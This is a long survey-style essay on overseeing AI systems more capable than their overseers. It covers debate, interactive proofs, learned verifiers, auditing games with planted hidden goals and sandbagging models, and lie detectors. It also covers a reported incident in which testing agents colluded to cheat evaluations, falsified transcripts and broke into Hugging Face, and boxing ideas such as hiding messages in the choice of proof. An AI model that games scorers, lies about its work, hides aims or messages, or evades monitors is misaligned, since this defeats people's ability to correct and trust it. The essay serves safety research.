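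The debaters may also have nothing to gain from colluding. If the winner gets a point and the loser loses one, their scores add up to zero, so no agreement can improve both. This discourages collusion only if their sole goal is to maximise their own scores. Two systems that both had the goal of reducing oversight could benefit from misleading the judge. The overseer could choose debaters with different training, or plant lies to see whether the opponent reports them. However, a model that recognises the test may behave differently the rest of the time.

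Yudkowsky's objection has much less force against proofs with several isolated provers, because these proofs already allow the provers to plan their answers together. The second prover can't learn from the first prover's code which random questions the first has just received. The overseer still has to keep the provers isolated, but can work on that without knowing their goals.

### Models that prove their own answers

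*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a model to be a good prover. A self-proving model gives an answer and then responds to a fixed verifier's questions about it. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Such answers have short proofs. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It can support this with the numbers 4 and −5, because

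4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks this equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. If the model claims 9 instead, it can't find two whole numbers that make the left side equal 9, because the left side is always a multiple of 18.

Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a random question from a stated distribution. If the verifiability is β and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, the model is right at least β − *s* of the time. Papernotes' summary of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, gives a verifiability of 96 per cent for the best method on the divisor task.

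That figure is an average, and it could fall if users asked different questions. But soundness holds for every question and every prover, so the verifier would still reject the wrong answers. Without proofs, the user of a model that is right 96 per cent of the time can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model holds its own conversations with the verifier, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. But if the verifier has a bug, this kind of training will reward the model for exploiting it.

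Both methods need a task that already has a sound verifier, and nobody has written one that checks whether an agent wants what the company intends.

### Verifiers that learn

When nobody can write the verifier, researchers can try to train one. In 2021, Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which a prover network and a verifier network learn by playing against each other. In their version, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day place this version at the level of NP. They also show that for some problems, the game's equilibrium need not be a valid proof system.

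Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used such a game in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) to make solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check. They told a single prover model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the earlier provers' solutions, including those that had fooled the previous verifier.

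They then trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. Results depended on how much computation had gone into the verifier's initial training compared with the prover's:

| Verifier's share of the prover's computation | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal | The verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds |
| 1/100 | After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps |
| 1/1,000 | Some attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
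| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. That would be a reason not to let a model check its own copies.

People also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow, so people judged them less accurately. The game produced solutions that people could judge about as well as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and people caught fewer of them, though this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

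Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether Python programs did what their descriptions required, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The protocols in which the verifier questioned one or two provers made it around 11 per cent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of that gap may come from how they trained the lone verifier, because a different training scheme made it much more accurate.

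*Neural Interactive Proofs* also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number, and those with two provers reduced it most. This count comes closer to measuring soundness than average accuracy does, but it covers only the test programs and the provers trained for the experiment. The paper warns that the methods don't guarantee safety, and that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

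### Why a learned verifier has no soundness theorem

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier in their game is sound under two assumptions. The prover could be any function, and the verifier has the best possible strategy, given that the prover will always choose the best reply to it. But nobody can guarantee that training finds this strategy, and the researchers say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover.

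In sum-check, the prover can't prepare for the verifier's random numbers. But a learned verifier's mistakes are built into its weights, so a prover can look for them in advance.

Suppose a learned verifier accepts one wrong solution in 10,000. If wrong solutions arrive at random, very few will pass. But a prover with a copy of the verifier could write 30,000 different wrong solutions, test them all, and submit only one that passes. It would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A more capable prover might find one much faster.

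Proving that a learned verifier is sound requires showing that no possible text makes it accept a wrong answer. This is as hard as proving that any other network never produces a forbidden output. The proof also needs a definition of "wrong answer", which the developers often lacked when they decided to train the verifier.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by building the protocol from checks that have known error rates and that a person carries out. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The person picks a random column *r* of 0s and 1s and computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, these differ at least half the time. She rejects *C* the first time they differ and accepts it if they match in a fixed number of checks.

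After five checks, a wrong table has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. If she overlooks one mismatch in ten, that limit rises to about 5 per cent. More checks would lower it, but they would also give her more chances to reject a correct table by mistake. If a correct table passes each check 98 per cent of the time, it passes five checks about 90 per cent of the time and 20 checks only about 67 per cent of the time.

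The guarantee holds whatever the model does, as long as the error rates are right. Zhang and colleagues say that a model could replace the person only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever strategy the prover uses. Nobody had such a limit for the models in their simulations, where one model questioned another about its answers to hard exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

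### Who checks the checker?

In his paper on verifiers, Yampolskiy argues that if one AI system checks another, the checker also needs a verifier, and so on without end, because every verifier might contain errors. The last verifier in the chain is typically a human, whose workings nobody can verify. A verifier that checks itself doesn't help, because an error might make it declare itself correct. He concludes that "100% accurate verification is not possible, even in theory", and that AI is therefore unverifiable.

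This argument applies to every proof anyone has checked, including proofs in school geometry, so it gives no special reason to distrust a proof about an AI system. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can get as much assurance as they are willing to commit resources to, although extra checkers add little if they tend to miss the same errors.

Gumbau Mezquita turns the regress into a theorem about a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below. He assumes every supervisor can rewrite itself in ways that might make it unsafe. His result about self-modification then applies to each supervisor, so a tower of any height has an uncertified system at the top. He also rejects weaker supervisors, because one that sees a system's behaviour on only some inputs will miss violations on the others.

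A simple proof checker fits neither description, because it doesn't rewrite itself and it judges a system by an argument about the system's code, like the proof about insertion sort, rather than by a sample of its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a design in which an AI must attach a safety proof to each action. He grants that the verifier stays fast, but objects that the AI would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

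Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle rely on a checker of this kind. A person or an AI system can search for a proof by any method, but a small core program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel doesn't have to change even if the prover becomes much more capable. Researchers can also use it to check proofs about verifiers. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) states interactive proofs and sum-check in Isabelle's language, so that a computer can check the soundness proof.

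The kernel could still contain a bug, and a very capable prover might find it before people do. But a kernel is short enough for experts to read in full, and someone else can write a second one in a different programming language and check every proof with both. People also have to trust the computer, the axioms and the translation of their question into a formal statement. For formal claims, the regress ends there because these stay the same from one proof to the next, so people can spend years examining them.

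### AI systems that assess their successors

Most evidence about whether a model is safe comes from experiments and judgements about what they mean, rather than from formal proofs, and AI systems are starting to do more of that work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The assessment produces an overall estimate of the probability that the new model is pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is low enough, the company uses the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

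The paper argues that this plan could fail even if none of the agents doing the research wants to sabotage it. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people systematically misjudge the results. One example is judging how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one. When agents are trained on people's approval, they learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

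Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that saves a test for hidden objectives in a file that the tested model can read, named "scheming_test.py". They also cite misbehaviour that required no long-term plan. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29 per cent of samples.

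Even if each paper is correct given its assumptions, people may combine the results wrongly. Suppose a company starts with a 50 per cent probability that its new model is scheming, and its agents write ten papers, each reporting a different test. An honest model would pass every test, and a schemer would pass each one 25 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls to about one in a million. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case any model would pass them. Then the probability that the model is scheming falls only to about 9 per cent.

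Treating each paper as weaker evidence because an AI wrote it would not be enough if the company still treated the tests as independent. Even if it assumed that a schemer would pass each test half the time, it would arrive at a probability of about 0.1 per cent, which is far too low. The company has to find the shared assumption, which is harder when the papers come from copies of one model and there are too many for people to read closely.

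In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this may happen too late in alignment research, because a company that relies on a wrong assessment may already have deployed a misaligned model. Debate and similar methods might improve the individual judgements, but they find that existing versions have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain conclusions that share assumptions. They propose testing new methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, to see whether help from an AI system brings the non-experts closer to the right answer.

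## Experiments with weaker overseers and stronger models

Researchers can test a weaker judge by having it assess a stronger model's answers to questions the researchers can already answer. A judge who is good at spotting wrong answers may be bad at working out the model's goals, which is a different task. The travel manager could learn to recognise a bad itinerary and still not know whether the agent had made a mistake or wanted a commission.

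### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an opponent, Houdini, tries to get past an overseer, the Guard. They measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the capability gap between two models by the difference in their ratings. Under the Elo formula, voters should prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in 11 when the gap is 400 points.

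The researchers also gave each model two ratings in every game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, and fitted lines to show how these change with general ability. The lines give these estimates for a 400-point gap:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
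| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that Houdini has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge choosing at random picks the right debater half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, and the debate estimate levels off near 50 per cent.

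The estimates also cover oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. In a game that favours neither side, a Guard who is 400 points weaker wins about 9 per cent of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance of success to 6 per cent, because the Guard wins each step only 24 per cent of the time.

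Closing the capability gap in steps helps when the game favours Guards. Suppose a Guard would be 700 points ahead of a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. Against a Houdini 1,000 points more capable, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15 per cent of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each Guard is 500 points ahead and wins about 95 per cent of the time, so all five steps succeed about 76 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that a Houdini who loses becomes a trustworthy Guard.

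The effect of a bigger capability gap on the overseer varied between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters didn't win more often. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdini more than the Guard because stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they hid their flaws better. All the Houdinis were following instructions to deceive, so the experiments don't show how a model would behave if it had its own reasons to deceive.

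### Debates with weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy. In consultancy, one model answers a question and defends its answer. In the paper's version of debate, a second model, the critic, also says whether it agrees. The judge then decides whether the answer is right.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score highly by approving everything. The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone and the gain from debate over consultancy. The Gemini and Opus models worked on 120 logic puzzles, and the others on 976 programming problems.

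| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. The third gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but a critic still helped it a great deal. A weak judge can therefore check some answers that it couldn't have found itself.

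Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The smaller gpt-oss model often didn't check them when it was the judge. When it reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the format. With a critic present, that share fell to 16 to 31 per cent, because the model tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

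Where debate helped, judges became about as accurate as their critics, so they would presumably also miss the errors their critics miss. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and that a program could check every answer in their experiments, which isn't true of advice or research plans.

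People can also benefit from debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In one experiment, people chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who dealt with a single model arguing for one side, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

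The debate group started below 50 per cent, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. A group that size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the final 57.6 per cent may be no better than chance. When the researchers combined judgements into group votes and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

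AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Very weak judges may do better with a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step before a judge decided. This method beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse than debate for two stronger ones. It also seems riskier than debate if the two models might agree on a lie.

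### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may do worse once a model has trained on its verdicts, because training rewards any answer that fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67 per cent of the problems. The model in training could solve slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge. Unlike the verifiers in OpenAI's prover-verifier games, this judge received no training of its own.

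When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, played by the same model, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a company without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

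In early experiments, though, the critic learned to write much longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless they are restricted. A weaker judge made the problem worse, but an extra round of debate made up for it. Extra rounds may therefore still be useful in training, even though they didn't help Elasky and colleagues' judges.

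### Searching for planted goals

In all these experiments, the judge only has to say whether an answer is right. In an auditing game, researchers instead give a model a hidden goal or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Anthropic researchers ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the aim. No common scale shows whether the teams were weaker than the model.

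Auditors may need more than conversation with a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. It also included normal models to test whether auditors made false accusations. The paper reports that access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the underperforming models.

Human auditors can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models to test it on. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in four ways, and trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor questioned a model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged any guess to be right.

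With ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

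Tools that read a model's activations generally helped less, sometimes because the auditor didn't follow up on what they found. One planted behaviour was hard-coding the expected test results so that code appeared to solve impossible problems. A tool picked out activity related to programming contest formats, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

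The auditor in AuditBench was probably stronger than the models it investigated. The main results are for Llama 3.3 70B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that this model ranks below a recent one with two billion parameters. AuditBench is therefore useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't show that a weaker auditor can audit a stronger model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and hadn't designed the experiment to make the auditor weaker. Three successes are weak evidence of a high success rate,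 since a method that catches 37 per cent of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time.

According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor developed for Anthropic's Claude 4 models found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. It also found that Claude 4 could drift into a state of "spiritual bliss" in conversation. Nobody had planted this behaviour, which was a by-product of ordinary training. However, Claude wasn't hiding it, so it was easier to find than a concealed aim.

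### Lie detectors

An auditor could simply ask a model about its goals if she could reliably tell when it was lying. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This definition makes lie detectors hard to test, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might be repeating a phrase without any belief about the sky.

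To deal with this, they trained 13 models to reveal a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model believed its user was a woman. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but said it didn't know the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers also told 31 ordinary models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts they knew.

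They tested four detectors. One was a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the reasoning and the answer. Two looked for signs of lying in the tested model's activations, either during the answer or when the model replied to the question "did you lie?" The fourth used the model's answers to unrelated questions. All four tended to work better on more capable models when the models were following instructions to lie, which is encouraging for oversight of stronger systems.

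However, most of the detectors did much worse on the models with trained-in lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the detector that read activations during the answer, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the one based on unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" detector.

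GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. It is also probably more capable than the models it judged, which have 27 billion parameters. The other three detectors are small classifiers, generally far less capable than the models. But two of them use activations, which a model's users never see, and the third uses the probabilities the model assigns to answering yes or no.

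Suppose a model denies having a certain goal, and an auditor thinks it is equally likely to be lying or honest. If a detector that is right 65 per cent of the time, both when the model is lying and when it is honest, finds no sign of lying, the probability that the model is honest rises only to 65 per cent. Cooney and colleagues give 95 per cent as an example of the confidence a safety argument might need.

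Better detectors could also help during training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that when detectors caught at least 90 per cent of lies, larger models had less undetected deception after training than before. But those detectors separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. On Cooney and colleagues' trained liars, the detectors that didn't read the reasoning scored at most 0.75.

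### Inferring a motive after an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Nobody had planted a motive for the attack, so investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did.

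OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

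The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Stolen answers would have been of less use to the agents because they had found a general way to cheat within four hours (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also had a reason to study the scorer, since they wrongly believed it would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way. The attack grew out of their joint work on getting the scorer to accept their cheating.

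The conclusion is plausible but not certain. OpenAI had earlier said that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI also supplied the evidence and limited the review to 7–13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, the company gave them a fuller set of transcripts in August. They say that, apart from exceptions they list, it withheld nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. There is also no known answer to check the conclusion against, as there is in an auditing game.

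Even if the finding is right, wanting to understand the scorer is probably an instrumental strategy. An agent might study the scorer because it wants high scores for their own sake, or because it wants to pass the test to gain influence later. The finding therefore explains the attack better than it explains the model's ultimate goals. The Decoder reports that METR had already called for independent investigations into which motives cause such incidents and how training produces them.

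The investigators didn't need to be better hackers than the agents because the agents had left a long written record of their plans, which a more careful system might not do.

### Stronger models and better-hidden aims

The experiments with planted goals may make auditing look easier than it is. Researchers can include a lie in a test only if they can show that the model believes otherwise, so someone must already be able to detect the lie in some situation. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small part of a model, which auditors may be able to interpret, whereas a goal that develops in ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model.

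This affects how strongly a clean audit counts as evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new model has one, and its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such an aim 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool did in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the probability to about 30 per cent. With a detection rate of 22 per cent, as with the hardest models, it falls only to about 44 per cent.

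Nobody has measured how often audits succeed when a model is much more capable than its auditors and hides an aim it developed in ordinary training. Good results with planted goals and moderate capability gaps don't guarantee that this rate is above zero, particularly if the model can recognise an audit. If the rate is zero, an audit that finds nothing leaves the probability of a hidden aim at 50 per cent.

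## Using only certified outputs from a stronger AI

An overseer who can't determine a model's goals could use only the outputs that pass a check she trusts. The travel manager partly does this when she looks up the flights and adds up the fares before paying. The total is the same whether or not the agent was trying to earn a commission. But this protects her only against faults that her checks cover, and only if the agent can't do harm except through the itinerary.

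### One bit from a sealed box

Yudkowsky's dialogue in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* considers an extreme version of this idea. Alice wants to build an oracle, here meaning an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds a way round each restriction she suggests. She proposes sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that the AI might use the currents in its transistors to send other signals, or manipulate the people who read its answers. She limits the answers to a few bits, and he points out that it could vary how long it takes to reply. She then controls the timing and asks only which of two policies is better. Bob says that an AI with bad goals could use even that answer to steer people towards building a hostile AI.

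Alice's last proposal works like this:

1. People choose a theorem in advance.
2. The AI looks for a proof of it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics.
3. A checker tests the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. Thermite destroys the checker, so nobody ever reads the proof.

Bob agrees that this might work. Whatever the AI wants, it can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof.

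The proof has to stay secret because a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI could hide a message in its choice of which one to send. If a proof has 100 places where either of two steps would work, the AI could use those choices to encode 100 bits, enough for about 20 letters. It could hide far more in a proof of several hundred pages.

Bob then complains that the box is "now useless". Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. At MIRI, he says, most of the work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them, so the box would have advanced MIRI's field by perhaps a month. The AI would be more helpful if it could suggest theorems, for example by outlining a tiling agent and proving something about it. But that would give it many ways to influence how people design future AI systems.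 Even if the theorem were true, the design could contain a trap in a part the theorem doesn't mention.

### Complete answers without a choice

The box also works for any NP problem, because every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check. Suppose a company wants to build a circuit that meets a coded specification. The AI gives the checker a design, but the checker reports only that a valid design exists, so the company still has no design to build from.

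If the checker released the design, though, the AI could choose among all the designs that pass. If one in 1,000 of those had a dangerous flaw that the specification didn't rule out, a hostile AI could pick a flawed one every time.

The company can avoid this by asking for the design one bit at a time, much as a comment under the dialogue on Arbital suggests. Suppose designs are three bits long and the valid ones are 011, 101 and 110:

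| Question | Answer | Design so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does any valid design start with 0? | Yes | 0 |
| Does any valid design start with 00? | No | 01 |
| Does any valid design start with 010? | No | 011 |

The company gets 011, the first valid design in numerical order, regardless of which one the AI prefers. If the flaws are unrelated to numerical order, the chance of getting a flawed design falls from near certainty to about one in 1,000.

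To support a "yes", the AI shows the checker a valid design, which the checker then discards. To support a "no", the AI has to prove that no such design exists, which may need an interactive proof such as sum-check. With interactive proofs, the box can in principle answer any PSPACE question, but the honest prover may need an infeasible amount of computation, and obtaining a million-bit design would take a million questions.

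A tighter specification sometimes achieves the same result with less work. The manager could ask for the cheapest itinerary that lands before nine, with ties broken alphabetically. Only one itinerary meets that description, and if the list of fares is short, she can check the answer by sorting the list.

The AI can still refuse to give a proof, and its refusals may influence what people do. Suppose the company asks for proofs that ten devices are possible and will build each device that the AI proves possible. An AI that could prove all ten could bring about any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations by choosing which proofs to withhold. If the company decides beforehand to build nothing unless it gets all ten proofs, the AI can choose only between all ten devices and none. The company can also release every answer at a fixed hour and count a late answer as a refusal, so that the timing reveals nothing.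 But a company that fixes all its questions in advance can't use one answer to choose the next question, so it needs a good plan of its own.

### The 722 manuscripts

Recent results in mathematics give some idea of how useful checked proofs are. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems, each with a proof a model had written in Lean. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claims include a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written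 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI published the proofs themselves, so the release lacks the safety of Alice's box. About 42 per cent of the main results are formally checked with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

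Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error in one of the three had also undermined the other two. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI claims an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

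*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the part of the collection without Lean proofs. By itself, this is weak evidence that Lean helps, because a single error caused all three withdrawals, and an error in a randomly chosen result would fall in the unformalised part about 58 per cent of the time. A better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean would reject any proof with an invalid step, such as a sign error.

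Without a formal proof, experts have to do the checking, and they are slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae.

These results make "useless" too strong a word for a machine that only proves theorems. But Bob was asking whether the box could protect people from dangerous AI, and proving a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't do that. His worry about who chooses the questions also applies here. Several mathematicians doubted that anybody at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this. A model that chooses its own problems has some influence over what people study next, though an unusual question isn't evidence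 of a hidden purpose.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people intended. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) illustrates this with the claim that every prime above 2 is odd. A careless or dishonest translator could write, "If *p* is prime and *p* = 4, then *p* is odd." Lean accepts a proof of this because no number meets both conditions, but the proof doesn't show that any prime is odd.

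In the same way, a travel agent could prove that any flight it books will cost less than one euro if the flight lands before taking off. No flight does this, so the manager would learn nothing about her bill from the proof.

Someone who doesn't trust the AI therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. If the AI wrote the statement as well as the proof, this reading is the only protection against an empty theorem. The reader can also have Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on, and have a different model translate the statement back into ordinary language.

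A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument to translate into Lean. The argument was meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, but it factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression is 1. The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in its Lean code. Lean accepted this proof of the theorem, which was true, but had not checked the argument the model was given.

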